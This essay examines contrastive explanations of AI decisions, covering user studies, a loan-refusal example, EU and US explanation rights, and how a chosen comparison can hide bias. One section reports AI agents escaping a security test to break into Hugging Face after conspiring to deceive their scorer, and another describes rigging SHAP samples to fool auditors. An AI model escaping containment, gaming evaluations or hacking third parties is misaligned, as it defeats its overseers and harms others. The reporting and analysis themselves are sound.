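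It is also unclear whether contrast produced the higher trust. Only two of the six contrastive explanations mentioned their foil, so in the other four, participants just saw a shorter explanation. The full explanations were often clumsy. The one about the ingredients stated both that the robot had not collected everything it needed and that it wanted to. In the last two scenarios, the full explanation mentioned guiding the rescuer, although the drone was delivering supplies. Winikoff also excluded 27 people because their answers to two sets of questions about trust did not match, which is risky when trust is one of the outcomes.

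The most surprising result was that, in the spatula and charging scenarios, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read full explanations. Confidence did not differ significantly between people who received contrastive explanations and those who received none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence.

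Participants' confidence in the robot's actions was probably justified. They knew that one side of the pancake was ready and that the robot had a spatula, so they could see that flipping the pancake was sensible. They had no such grounds for confidence in how the system made decisions, because they had not seen its reasons. The experiment also never showed a system making a mistake, so a participant who approved of everything would have looked like an excellent judge, and any drop in confidence would have looked like harm. To find out whether explanations make confidence more accurate, researchers have to include some bad decisions and see whether people notice them.

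Winikoff also cites a 2021 study of self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues. People who read contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people who read plain "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

### Learning from a likely mistake

The largest of these trials measured what people could do without the system after they had used it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested the framework from Krzysztof Gajos's group, in which the foil is the choice a person would probably have made.

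Participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented people. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The program recommends pilates, with the contrastive explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is gentle and people can do it indoors in a group.

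Buçinca and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the foil, using choices that other members of the public had made without help. A second model, trained on an expert's choices, supplied the correct answers and identified how the two exercises differed. A language model then described those differences in sentences.

Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The analysis included 628 of the 800 people recruited online. The table gives averages adjusted for participants' scores on the first five questions.

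| Group | Correct on the last five questions | Followed the program when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that used the predicted foil than from ordinary explanations. The difference was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five, and the data are compatible with anything from a very small effect to a moderate one. The two groups made about equally good decisions while they had the program (56% and 58% correct), so measuring only those decisions would have missed the benefit.

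The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people in the AI groups who got fewer than 20% of answers right, but they do not describe doing the same for people without AI. The exclusions could make the AI groups look better. This matters less for comparisons among the AI groups, because the same rule applied to all of them.

If contrastive explanations work by answering the question a person has in mind, the choice of foil should matter, but the evidence for this is weaker. The predicted foil did better than a random one by six points, which was not quite statistically significant. A random exercise was often a reasonable suggestion, which may have narrowed the gap. People who had entered their own choice received the most accurate foil possible, yet they did not learn significantly more than people with ordinary explanations, or significantly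 less than people with a predicted foil. When their choice matched the program's, there was nothing to contrast, so they saw an ordinary explanation, which makes this group's results hard to interpret.

How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. They felt as competent and independent with a random foil as with a predicted one, so these ratings would give a designer no reason to prefer the predicted foil. People who made their own choice first felt less competent, less independent and less connected to the program than those given a predicted foil, perhaps because the program kept explaining why they were wrong.

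The gains were also uneven. With the predicted foil, people who scored high on a test of willingness to consider opposing views got 52% of the final questions right, compared with 42% for those who scored low. Nobody tested whether the learning lasted beyond the session. The task involved easily learned facts, such as that pilates improves flexibility, and Buçinca and colleagues expect less learning in tasks such as hiring.

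### When the advice is wrong

The program in the exercise study gave bad advice in four of its 14 answers. On those questions, people with AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Contrastive explanations did not reduce this harm, but they had little chance to, because whenever the recommendation was wrong, the predicted foil it was compared with was wrong too.

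An explanation can instead argue both for and against the system's answer, so that the foil is the answer being wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school, so they could follow the arguments but could rarely solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

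| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | All judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Only the group that read both sides accepted clearly more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group with no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who read the model's full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly, mostly because they accepted more of the right ones. Each group also made fewer than 200 judgments, so chance could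 easily produce a gap of six or seven points.

Palod and colleagues also claim that one-sided explanations and written reasoning increased false trust compared with no explanation. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47%, and lowest in the group that read both sides, at 41%. The claim fits a different measure, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, but one-sided arguments raised that share by only about five percentage points and full reasoning by about two. Participants' sense of understanding again poorly matched their accuracy. They rated the full reasoning and its summary least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although readers of the full reasoning tied for the most correct judgments.

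Buçinca and colleagues cite some support from a different task, a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which people checked factual claims with a language model's help. Seeing evidence for and against a claim made people less likely to follow the model when it was wrong. This result is a better reason than higher trust to use contrast in risky decisions, because the study included cases where the model could mislead people.

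### Whose question did the experiment answer?

In most of these experiments, the researchers or their program chose the foil, and participants never asked a question. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that steers ships away from collisions. The system compared its proposed manoeuvre with staying on course and with one alternative, such as turning to port, and cited the objective on which its own manoeuvre had the largest advantage. The researchers chose the type of alternative they thought a seafarer would consider. Four experienced officers found the comparisons helpful for understanding the system's aims, particularly when several ships were involved, but the extra information could also add to their workload. Four people's opinions can help improve the display, but they can't show whether the comparisons would help officers catch dangerous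 manoeuvres more often.

Preferences also vary with the situation. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people recruited through personal contacts ranked explanations of events in a smart home. They preferred causal explanations in some situations and counterfactual ones, which can tell a person what to change, in others. A resident who wants the heating back on is asking a different question from one who wonders why it went off, so an average preference across both would not help a designer much.

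Even an explanation with the right foil can fail to improve a decision if people ignore it or already know what it contains. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly did not look at them in detail. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, most explanations added almost nothing to what they could work out themselves, but when they tried to detect deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. The loan officer can already see an applicant's debts, so telling her about them will help only if she overlooked them or misjudged how much they matter.

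The evidence therefore supports using contrast to shorten explanations and, in at least one task, to teach people a little more than ordinary explanations do. It does not yet show that people benefit because the explanation answers their own question. To test this directly, researchers could ask users to state their foil, then give some of them an explanation that addresses it and others an equally long and equally true explanation that addresses a different foil. The system would have to be wrong sometimes, so that always trusting it was not the best policy, and participants would have to work without it again some weeks later.

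## Different askers of the same AI decision: users, developers, regulators and courts

Outside experiments, people usually ask about an AI decision because they want to do something about it. When a bank's program refuses a loan, the applicant wants the money and the developer wants to know whether the program needs repair. An auditor wants to know how the bank treats its customers, and a judge may have to decide who should pay for any harm. All four can ask why the program refused the loan and need different answers.

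### One refusal, four questions

Suppose the bank's records still show an £8,000 car loan that the applicant has paid off. She owes £4,000, but the program uses £12,000, so it gives her 12 points instead of the 20 she needs. The table shows what each person might ask, with invented answers.

| Who asks | Question | Foil | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did you refuse me, and what would change that? | The bank approves her | The program counted a car loan of £8,000. Without it, she would have passed. |
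| Developer | Why did the program refuse her when it should have approved her? | The output the designers intended | The program was reading last year's copy of the debt records. |
| Auditor | What drives refusals in general? | Other groups of applicants, or a different rule | Old debts cause 3% of refusals, mostly among people who have recently changed banks. |
| Court | Whose conduct caused her loss? | What each party should have done | The car-loan company reported the repayment on time, but the bank did not update its records. |

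All four answers can be true, but they are poor substitutes for each other. The answer given to the developer doesn't tell the applicant what she can do, and hers doesn't help the developer find the fault. If the bank tells her only that £8,000 less debt would have been enough, she may try to pay off a debt when she needs to correct a record. She can only discover the error if the bank tells her which debts it counted.

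The auditor asks a general question, and the other three ask particular ones. The developer and the court also have a standard in mind. A developer has no reason to look for a fault when the program refuses somebody it was designed to refuse, and a court needs to know what the bank should have done before it can blame the bank.

### What users ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled an influential inventory of users' questions in *Questioning the AI*. They started with the explanations that existing methods could produce, wrote down the questions each could answer, and arrived at nine categories. Four cover the system's training data, output, performance and overall workings. The other five are "why?", "why not?", "what if?", what would have to change to get a different result, and what could change without affecting the result.

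Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM, asking them to recall what users wanted to know and then showing them the categories on cards. The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the categories. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that did not apply to AI products generally, such as a request for a summary of an article. They derived five new forms of question from the remaining 24.

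The interviews also show why people ask. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted to know the reason for a delay so they could decide what to do next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might solve a smaller problem. Another designer found that doctors disliked hearing how a system had arrived at its treatment recommendation. They already knew how to choose treatments, and wanted help with everything around the decision.

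The inventory is imperfect evidence of what people ask. The designers were reporting other people's questions, and some of the 170 came up after the designers had seen the cards, which makes the good fit less impressive. The products mostly supported analysis and decision-making at work, so their users were more like the loan officer than the applicant.

Later studies involved other groups of people. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) collected 54 questions and people's reasons for asking them. One participant asked how to get a lower-risk result, then asked about the algorithm and its data, mainly to learn when she could rely on the system. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) studied experts and lay people as they used an AI system, and added 11 questions to the inventory. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected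 by algorithmic decisions, used a shortened list because the full one would have taken participants too long to read. A designer can use such a list to find foils she had overlooked, but she cannot learn from it which foil a particular user has in mind, and it is of little use to a court.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, on a set of computer security problems. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but hundreds of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

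METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why the agents did it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigation concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already found a method of producing the required answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. An agent in that position would gain little from stealing an answer but could gain a lot from learning how to fool the scorer.

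That was the most common motive, but not the only one. Greenblatt (2026) notes that other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for login details. The evidence comes largely from reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not reflect their actual reasons. METR also had to use other AI agents to read much of it, and found them often unreliable. But the actions of the agents under investigation fit the conclusion, since they had spent days working together to deceive the scorer before the attack began.

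In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and attributes it to OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and "without proper oversight". It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

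METR's explanation and California's can both be true because they have different foils. METR asked why the agents attacked to study the scorer rather than to get the answers. The safeguards were the same either way, so they cannot explain that difference. California asks why the test ended in an attack on another company instead of staying contained. It compares the test with a properly guarded one, in which the same agents would presumably have had the same motive, so the motive cannot explain that difference. The motive and the inadequate safeguards may still both have been necessary, since the agents would not have attacked without a motive and would have failed against good enough safeguards.

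In Hart and Honoré's terms, METR conducted an explanatory inquiry and California is conducting an attributive one. Under their rules, a later voluntary act usually replaces earlier carelessness as the cause, as when a stranger pours petrol on a dying fire. This might help OpenAI if an AI agent's act is voluntary in their sense, which is doubtful. Even then, they make an exception when a car owner leaves the doors unlocked where theft is common, and the owner's carelessness still counts as a cause. OpenAI's position is similar if it knew that its agents were likely to try to escape. California can therefore accept everything METR found about the agents' motives.

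OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Compared with those labs' safeguards, OpenAI's may look normal. California instead compares them with what it thinks a lab ought to do, a standard that the whole industry could fail to meet. The World Food Authority's officials and the peasant disagreed about the cause of the Indian famine for much the same reason.

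California still has to prove that the safeguards it has in mind would have made a difference. OpenAI has said that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This supports California's view that an earlier warning was possible, but a warning prevents an attack only if somebody acts on it. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If so, the company's response to warnings may matter as much as its lack of monitoring.

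### What the law requires

People affected by ordinary automated decisions often have a legal right to an explanation. The laws rarely specify a foil, but their wording favours some comparisons over others.

The leading European judgment, the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

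Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this includes a right to an explanation of how the system actually used their data to reach the result. The main purpose of this right is to let them challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy it. For these people, the court therefore rejected the sort of complete account that Hempel's model favours.

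In its judgment, the court suggested that for credit profiles like CK's, it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation whose foil is another outcome for the same person. The court lets national judges accept this form but doesn't make it compulsory. CK also had a more unusual question, because the favourable score she received did not match the profile that led to the refusal. If the national court confirms the mismatch, the agency must explain why the two results differ. Miller would call this a bi-factual question, since both results occurred.

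Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a similar right against organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems, including most of those that assess people's credit. It applies even if an employee makes the final decision, as long as the decision is based on the system's output and seriously affects the person. The organisation must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. To explain that role, a bank would have to compare its decision with the one it would have reached without the system. A list of changes to the applicant's finances would not show whether the loan officer had considered the case herself or simply accepted the system's advice.

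The right in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported an amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 in the case of credit assessment. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so a lawyer might argue that it already applies, but an applicant would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

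In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not simply say that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the qualifying score. But it does not have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that hers was too short. It also does not have to tell her what would have led to an approval.

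The regulation's official commentary comes closer than the European rules to specifying a foil. A lender that uses a scoring system may pick out the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that gives much the same results as one of these. With the loan program, the comparison with all applicants makes her short time in the job the main reason. But suppose the people who only just passed average £44,000 in income, three years in their jobs and £7,000 in debt. Compared with them, she loses two points on income, two on time in the job and five on debt, so debt becomes the main reason. Both notices would be true and follow the commentary, but they would suggest that she change different things.

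### The power to choose the foil

In *Explanatory Pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) defend fitting explanations to the people who ask for them. They treat explaining as communication that helps an audience understand something, which means being able to draw the conclusions they need for their purposes. On this view, judging whether a program is explainable requires knowing to whom and for what purpose.

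Nyrup and Robinson also argue that their approach makes disagreements about purposes explicit. For example, a bank may want its letters to persuade customers that its decisions are fair, while a consumer group wants the letters to help customers find mistakes. The bank and the group could agree on every fact about a letter and still disagree on whether it was a good explanation.

Fitting explanations to askers requires only the selection thesis, so the truth need not depend on who asks. The more serious objection is that the bank usually writes the letter and can therefore choose the foil. By choosing a convenient one, it can give a true answer that hides something important.

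Suppose another bank gives the applicant 22 points, then deducts ten because she lives in a district where most people belong to an ethnic minority. Her neighbour starts with 31 points and loses ten as well. The pass mark is 20, so the bank refuses her with 12 points and approves him with 21. If she asks why it approved him and not her, the bank can truthfully answer that she has more debt. The bank would have approved her without the deduction, but Lipton's difference condition excludes the deduction from the answer because it applies to both of them.

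Other kinds of explanation can hide the deduction too. If a feature attribution compares the applicant only with people from the same district, the applicant's address gets a score of zero. The bank could also give a counterfactual explanation, that £8,000 less debt would have been enough, without mentioning that a different address would have been enough too. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* warned in 2019 that such explanations, which highlight some features and withhold others, give decision-makers unchecked power.

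Someone could deliberately choose a reference group that understates how much a program relies on a sensitive feature, such as sex or race. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) left a program unchanged but calculated its Shapley values against an unrepresentative sample of people, chosen to pass the statistical checks they expected an auditor to make. This reduced the sensitive feature's apparent importance by up to 90%.

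The bank answered the applicant's question about her neighbour without serving her purpose, which was to find out whether she had been treated fairly. A defender of fitted explanations can reply that the answer was correct and that she is free to ask another question, but she has no reason to ask about her address unless she already suspects the rule. Nyrup and Robinson's approach can count the bank's letter as a poor explanation because it did not serve her purpose, while a theory that considers only whether the answer fits the stated question cannot.

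The choice of questions also affected what the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. METR disclosed all this, and these limits do not make its account of the agents' motives less accurate. But someone who read only that account would learn much more about the agents and the flawed test than about how well OpenAI had supervised the agents.

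### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to state the foil, so that the applicant knows the bank compared her only with her neighbour. Comparing her with somebody from outside her district would also help, but she may not know that the district matters, and the bank cannot freely give her other people's financial details.

Lawmakers can specify the comparison themselves, as the American commentary partly does. If most of the bank's applicants live elsewhere, comparing her with the average applicant would reveal the deduction, and the bank would have to mention her address because the commentary does not allow lenders to leave out a principal reason. But if nearly all its applicants live in the district, the average applicant also loses nearly ten points, so her address would not be listed as a reason.

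Someone independent of the bank could also choose the cases to compare. In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to provide a list of scores, calculated by the same rule, from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The agency objected that its methods were a trade secret. The EU Court of Justice held that a company citing trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge can therefore examine comparisons that the applicant cannot, but this happens one case at a time and usually only after somebody has complained.

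Auditors do not have to wait for a complaint. They can run the program on thousands of applications, change only the address and see whether the decisions change, which would quickly expose the ten-point deduction. They should also draw their own reference sample, given what Laberge and colleagues were able to hide. However, changing the address alone may make no difference if the program uses other information closely linked to the district, such as where people went to school. Comparing approval rates between districts could reveal the pattern, but the rates may also differ because of income or debt, so the auditors would still have to find out why they differ.

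An audit also doesn't answer the applicant's own question. If it exposes the deduction, she can show that the bank refused her because of the rule, since she had 22 points without it. Someone in the same district who started with 18 points was subject to the same unfair rule, but the bank would have refused him anyway.
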